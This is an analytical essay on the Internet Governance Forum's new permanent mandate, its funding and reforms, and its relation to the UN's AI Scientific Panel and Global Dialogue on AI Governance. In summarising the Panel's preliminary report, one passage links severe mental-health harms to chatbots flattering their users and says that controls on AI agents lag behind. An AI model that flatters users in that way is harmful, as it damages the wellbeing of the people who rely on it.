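In his CircleID article *Why the IGF Now Sits at the Fault Line*, network engineer Amin Dayekh accepts that the forum has gained no formal authority. But he argues that permanent institutions build up staff, routines and the power to summarise, and that other UN offices eventually start to treat their summaries as reference points. Governments could then settle a policy elsewhere, bring it to the forum for discussion and present it afterwards as the product of wide consultation, which Dayekh calls "procedural laundering".

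In his main example, which comes from outside the forum, African governments coordinate digital policy among themselves and consult engineers and community groups late. The forum's messages currently carry too little weight to be much use for laundering anything. The danger would grow if reformers made those messages more authoritative, so people who want a more influential forum should take his warning more seriously than those who are content for it to remain a place for discussion.

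Supporters of permanence answered some of these worries at the April 2026 webinar that Cassa and Esterhuysen describe. Isabel Lois, a Swiss official, said that the dialogue could make the forum easier to approach for governments unfamiliar with it, as long as it did not become an intergovernmental track. Craig Stanley-Adamson, who leads the British government's work on internet governance, thought that the review had exceeded many expectations, but he too warned against separating governments from everyone else. Cassa and Esterhuysen themselves say that other UN bodies have become more bureaucratic and less open as they became established, but they and the other supporters think that the forum can avoid this.

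More encouragingly, the resolution refers to stakeholders or the multistakeholder approach 51 times, compared with 19 in the 2015 review and 22 in the Tunis Agenda, according to CircleID. The new text is longer than the 2015 one, but it also has more of these references per paragraph. However, governments wrote them in a room that other stakeholders could not enter, which is a reason to judge the forum's independence by who sets its agenda and who funds it.

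### Money and reform in 2026

It was a bad year to ask for new staff. Less than two weeks after the resolution, the Assembly's budget committee finished work on a regular UN budget of $3.45 billion for 2026. That was $270 million less than in 2025, with almost 19% fewer posts, according to *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). United Nations University (2026) puts the loss at nearly 2,900 posts. An approved budget only authorizes spending, and the UN runs short of cash when member states pay their dues late or not at all.

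UN DESA gathered experts in New York on 14 and 15 April to discuss how to carry out the forum's permanent mandate. The meeting report (Internet Governance Forum, 2026) says that support from the regular budget "is expected to be partial". Most of the money for staff, premises and activities will still come from outside that budget. The experts wanted more donations from telecoms and technology companies. They also asked for the funding arrangements to be explained clearly to the forum's community, many of whom presumably thought that permanence had secured the forum's funding.

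The resolution asked for the Secretary-General's funding proposal during the Assembly's eightieth session, which ended in September 2026. It is unclear whether he submitted one. Supporters of the forum disagree on what it should contain. At the webinar, Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society called for predictable, long-term funding instead of reliance on donations, while Stanley-Adamson defended voluntary contributions as part of the forum's past success. Donations have an advantage at the moment because cuts to the regular budget do not affect them. They also weaken the charge that the UN is absorbing the forum, since most of the forum's money comes from elsewhere.

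De la Chapelle did not get his full review. *Shaping What Comes Next*, a participant's account from the Social Web Foundation, describes the April meeting as small and by invitation only, with wider consultations to follow. The experts recommended reviewing the purpose of each part of the forum before redesigning it, and putting the work between meetings on a three-year cycle. They also proposed a one-year trial of "policy labs", light groups that would produce short papers on new problems. They said the Leadership Panel should continue at least through 2026, with more members from the Global South and clearer terms for working with the Advisory Group.

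Cassa and Esterhuysen want the Advisory Group to plan two or three years ahead and to choose subjects that governments and companies find uncomfortable, such as surveillance, taxation and military uses of digital technology. They also propose short policy briefs on one or two questions a year, drawing on the national and regional forums. Jordan Carter, of Australia's domain name administrator, suggested age limits for social media as a trial subject. The briefs are the most promising of the reforms because they could set out the options and disagreements without claiming a consensus, which is close to what the 2012 working group recommended. Cassa and Esterhuysen also ask for an independent assessment that would question people outside the forum, which could fill some gaps in the evidence about its influence.

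The two sets of proposals differ on the dialogue among governments. The expert group would adapt existing formats, such as the high-level track and the ministerial meetings that hosts hold the day before the opening. Governments would help plan the dialogue around their needs, and the experts recommended the example of Norway, which designed a meeting between governments and companies in 2025. Cassa and Esterhuysen think that developing countries asked for something more substantial and that another slot in the programme will not satisfy them. They are probably right about the politics. If the G77 and China conclude that the dialogue in paragraph 101 is just a renamed ministerial session, they will have good reason to revive the demand for a body of their own.

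The Nairobi meeting in December 2026 will be the first under the permanent mandate. DotAsia's *Words to Action* (2026) gives its theme as "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence". So far, the preparations do not suggest that permanence has made planning easier. On 16 April, four months after the resolution and eight before the meeting, Kenya announced that it would host, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Briefing to Member States* (2026). Minutes from an IGF working group show that the secretariat was still settling the venue at the end of April and waiting for the names of the new Advisory Group. The first open consultations took place in Nairobi in late June, according to CADE's *IGF 2026 preparatory process begins with open consultations and MAG meeting* (2026). The April expert group suggested holding the forum at one of the UN's regional headquarters in years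 when no country offers to host.

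## The UN's AI panel and AI dialogue compared with the forum

The forum's Nairobi meeting has AI in its theme, but the General Assembly has set up two other bodies for that subject. The idea for them came from the UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts whom Guterres had asked for advice. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, describes a "global governance deficit" in which principles are widely discussed, but institutions are few and compliance is often voluntary. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the report recommended a scientific panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and regular policy talks informed by the panel's work.

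In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to create an AI panel and an AI dialogue. The Compact called for a multidisciplinary panel with balanced geographic representation, and for a dialogue between governments and others alongside existing UN meetings, but it left most of the details open. Costa Rica and Spain led six months of talks on those details, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025.

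### Forty experts and two days a year

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the AI Panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their independence.

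Like the Panel, the forum's Advisory Group has forty members, but the Secretary-General appoints them without the Assembly's approval. The Panel's appointment procedure looks like a compromise, since CSIS reports that many governments stressed states' right to shape the Panel, while many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit.

The Panel writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can describe a policy's likely effects but cannot tell governments to adopt it. It presents the report at the AI Dialogue, and its co-chairs also update the Assembly up to twice a year.

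The AI Dialogue meets annually for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. *UN AI Governance*, by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, points out that the summary has less political weight because governments do not negotiate it.

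Whether the Dialogue should lead to a negotiated text was contentious. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) records that the June 2025 draft envisaged a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. The July draft replaced this with a declaration, which governments would still negotiate. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", as an input to the Assembly's review of the Compact. The result may be very general, but governments will have agreed to it, which is not true of the forum's messages.

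The talks also narrowed the mandate to non-military AI. The second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. By July, the draft applied that limit to the Panel and the Dialogue themselves, and the Assembly kept it.

The resolution provides no new money. It asks the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and encourages donations, which must be public. The ITU, UNESCO, the UN's technology office and the Secretary-General's own office share the work of the secretariat.

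The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that participants in a policy discussion thought the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. The text convening the Dialogue is less clear, since it provides for meetings "annually" with no end date but names venues only for 2026 and 2027. On either reading, the Dialogue faces the kind of deadline that the forum faced until it recently became permanent.

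### Why AI did not go to the forum

Resolution 79/325 does not mention the forum, so the reasons for passing it over must be inferred from what governments asked for. The best evidence is the June draft, which suggests that some governments wanted the AI talks to end in a General Assembly resolution. They could not have held such talks at the forum, because it does not negotiate.

The forum would also have given governments less control over the agenda. Governments share the forum's Advisory Group with companies, civil society and engineers, whereas two ambassadors run the AI Dialogue. CSIS quotes China's warning that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". All countries can attend the forum, but a government there is one participant among many. In the 2025 review, the G77 and China complained that governments had gained no larger role.

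Another weakness of the forum was its lack of a scientific arm. Its intersessional groups collect experience from volunteers, which helps people compare policies but cannot establish how fast AI is advancing or how well safeguards work. The need for scientific advice explains the AI Panel better than the Dialogue, because the Assembly could have had the Panel report to the forum.

Timing probably mattered too. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, the forum's mandate had four months left.

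The argument that AI falls outside the forum's remit is weaker, because the Tunis Agenda lets the forum take up emerging issues and its participants had already been working on AI for years. Resolution 79/325 does, however, cover matters that have little to do with running the internet, such as high-performance computing and human oversight of AI systems.

The messages from the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa suggested a policy network on AI, which started work the following year. It holds monthly online meetings that anyone can join, and it tries to look at AI from the perspective of the Global South. Its 2023 report covered gender and race, the environment, and the compatibility of different countries' AI rules. The 2024 report added liability and labour. Much of this overlaps with the subjects the Assembly later gave the AI Dialogue.

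The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025) recommends that the forum set up a dedicated AI track, with the network as its coordinating hub. The brief came out after the Assembly had created the new bodies, so it was too late to make the forum the UN's main venue for AI. The network's position was also insecure, because it had a one-year mandate that the forum had renewed twice. In 2025 it began preparing standard speaking points for members to use at other AI meetings. This is a sensible way to spread its recommendations, but it also suggests that the network could not count on people at those meetings to seek them out.

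The United States had objected to new UN bodies before the Compact existed. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, quotes a confidential American paper that called new mechanisms "premature" until it was clearer what existing agencies could not do. Supporters of the forum had a related concern. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, advise the AI Dialogue to use the forum's existing network of national meetings and working groups instead of building its own.

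Some evidence suggests that duplication is a problem. At the first AI Dialogue, a UNESCO official presented a survey of the UN's work on AI that had found 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities. Only 87 involved more than one entity, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The new bodies also take up staff time at the UN, which is cutting posts.

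The AI Dialogue falls short of the forum most clearly in openness. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains that non-governmental participants needed accreditation and that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. Someone without an organisation can speak at the forum but could only watch the AI Dialogue online. Travel was another barrier, and in April 2026 the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* asked for help with travel costs for participants from developing countries.

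The UN General Assembly had a chance to link the two processes in December 2025, when it made the forum permanent in resolution 80/173. The resolution has four paragraphs on AI. The Assembly notes the Compact's approach to AI (paragraph 84) and encourages partnerships to give developing countries training, computing power and access to open models (paragraph 85). It asks a working group of UN agencies to map existing help of this kind, fill the gaps and report to the first AI Dialogue (paragraph 86). It also notes the work to establish the Panel and welcomes the Dialogue (paragraph 87).

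None of these paragraphs mentions the forum. The paragraphs on the forum refer to "emerging technologies" but do not mention AI. The resolution asks the UN in general terms to avoid "wasteful duplication", but does not divide the work between the forum and the AI Dialogue.

| | The forum | The AI Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Tunis Agenda, paragraph 72; resolution 80/173 | Global Digital Compact; resolution 79/325 |
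| Who sets the agenda | Advisory Group of 40 people from governments and other groups, after public calls | Two ambassadors, after consultations |
| Who speaks | Anyone may attend; session organisers choose their speakers | Governments in their own segments; governments and accredited organisations in mixed sessions |
| Source of evidence | Participants' experience and volunteer working groups | Annual report of the AI Panel |
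| Output | Messages, which nobody negotiates | Co-chairs' summary, which nobody negotiates; "common understandings" between governments after the second meeting |
| Who must respond | Nobody; the Assembly calls on UN bodies to take results into account | Nobody; the Assembly encourages UN bodies to consider contributions |
| Money | Mostly donations, with the host paying for the meeting; some regular UN money possible | Existing UN resources and public donations |
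| Duration | Permanent; about five days a year, plus work between meetings | Up to two days a year; the Assembly may reconsider it from September 2027 |

### The first AI Dialogue

The AI Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, in the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit and the annual WSIS Forum, a separate meeting that follows up the 2003 and 2005 summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. The United Nations also puts attendance at 3,000.

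*The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance at over 4,200. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, gives the same figure and cites a UN page. The higher number may include registrations or online participants, but neither source explains the difference. The figure of about 1,500 that also appears in accounts of the meeting refers to the 1,532 written submissions the UN received.

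The lower figure is close to the forum's in-person attendance in Lillestrøm, but more ministers attended the AI Dialogue. Some of them may have come to Geneva for the other events that week, so it is too early to say that the Dialogue engages governments more than the forum does.

The Panel's co-chairs, Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented a preliminary report. Ressa is also vice-chair of the forum's Leadership Panel. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, the report found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. At that pace, task length would grow between three and eight times between annual reports, so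 the Panel's shorter briefs may matter more than its main report.

The report also links severe mental health harms to chatbots' tendency to flatter users. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence. That leaves the governments at the Dialogue to decide what to do about the findings.

The Global Dialogue's format gave participants little chance to discuss what they had heard. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* proposed limiting government statements to two slots on the first day and having a government and a non-governmental co-chair lead each thematic discussion. It also set aside three hours on the second afternoon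 for governments and others to discuss the earlier sessions together. The final programme cut these closing discussions to ninety minutes and gave another ninety to government statements. The chair still had to apologise to delegations that did not get to speak.

The statements differed most on human rights. According to the EJIL: Talk! article, the statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the G77 and China did not mention rights, dignity or freedom, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. But Uruguay also delivered the G77 statement. A bloc's statement contains only what all its members can accept, so the omission does not show that every member opposes mentioning rights.

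Governments also disagreed about what kind of rules they wanted. Mali asked for clear international rules and a sovereign right for developing countries to control their data. The Netherlands wanted national systems that work together, without "one rulebook for the world". Malawi's minister said that countries like his had to meet the same standards as everyone else without the resources to do so. In the earlier consultations, according to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety.

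The United States did not attend the Dialogue's launch in New York in September 2025, but it spoke in Geneva, so accounts that describe it as absent are only partly right. The day before the launch, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the same office, spoke for the United States in Geneva. Richardson, in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, reports that she called for wide adoption of AI and for industry to be a full partner, because companies often understand the technology better than governments do.

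The United States showed low regard for the meeting by sending an adviser when 60 ministers attended, but it kept a channel of communication open. A month earlier, a State Department official had opposed global AI standards but seen value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes four areas of "emerging convergence" listed in the co-chairs' summary. The first is that AI has great promise if countries build capacity and weigh the risks. The second is that gaps in infrastructure and skills determine who benefits. The third is that developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution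 can govern AI alone.

Few delegations would have objected to any of these points, so the summary is of limited use to a negotiator. It presents human rights as a point of agreement, even though they were one of the clearest divisions in the statements. The forum's messages have a similar weakness. To address it, governments recommended in 2012 that the forum record where opinions diverge, and the same practice would suit the AI Dialogue just as well.

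### From discussion to action

Just before the Geneva meeting, Pielemeier and colleagues wrote about what the AI Dialogue could learn from internet governance. Two of them work for the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups. They credit the WSIS process with including groups other than governments and with tying digital policy to development, which gave poorer countries a reason to take part. They also think it was wise not to pursue a treaty or bring technical standards under UN control. They think the process's main failing was a lack of action and accountability. They want the AI Dialogue to gather commitments from governments and companies and to track publicly whether they keep them.

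Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research group Digital Futures Lab, were less hopeful in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which they wrote for the same organisation's website after the meeting. They argue that many of the harms discussed in Geneva were already well documented, so further discussion adds little unless somebody has the authority to act on it. They also say that the Dialogue rarely identified which companies and governments were responsible for the harms. They call for mandatory disclosure and "enforceable red lines".

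The two articles disagree about whether the lack of binding rules is a strength. The forum's history partly supports each side. Two decades of open discussion produced few decisions that anyone can trace to the forum, as Aneja and Gupta would expect. But enhanced cooperation, the attempt to give governments a stronger collective role, produced nothing. The AI negotiations suggest that binding rules would meet the same resistance, since governments would not commit even to a non-binding declaration in 2025.

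Aneja and Gupta are probably right about the problem, but the AI Dialogue cannot provide the enforcement they want. They complain that the meeting largely ignored AI in warfare, but the Assembly had excluded military uses from the Dialogue's mandate. Their complaint about domestic surveillance is stronger, since nothing in the resolution kept that subject off the agenda.

Their more modest proposals look achievable. The Dialogue would help national regulators with disclosure requirements, procurement standards and incident reporting systems. Those regulators already have legal powers, so the UN would not need any. The forum's clearest success, the manual on community networks that Brazil's regulator endorsed, worked this way.

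In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). This would include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House accepts that it would not constrain the United States or China, but thinks it could help countries caught between rival sets of rules. Companies could also avoid paying for the same certification several times.

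Public tracking of commitments, which Pielemeier and colleagues propose, would be difficult. The Dialogue has no staff of its own, and companies tend to commit to things they already intend to do. The child safety pledge that Guterres proposed in Geneva is an early test. By the next meeting, the secretariat could publish who has signed it and what they have done since.

Both articles favour work in the regions between the annual meetings. Aneja and Gupta want recurring regional meetings with the resources to shape the Dialogue's priorities, and the forum's national and regional network could host some of them. After the Geneva meeting, CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* encouraged the Dialogue's co-chairs and secretariat to consult people at the forum. The Nairobi meeting is the forum's only global meeting before the next Dialogue, in New York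 on 3 and 4 May 2027.

The new co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The president of the General Assembly appointed them on 16 October 2026, less than seven months before the meeting. Preparations for Geneva took eight months, and the co-chairs there did not have to get governments to agree on anything.
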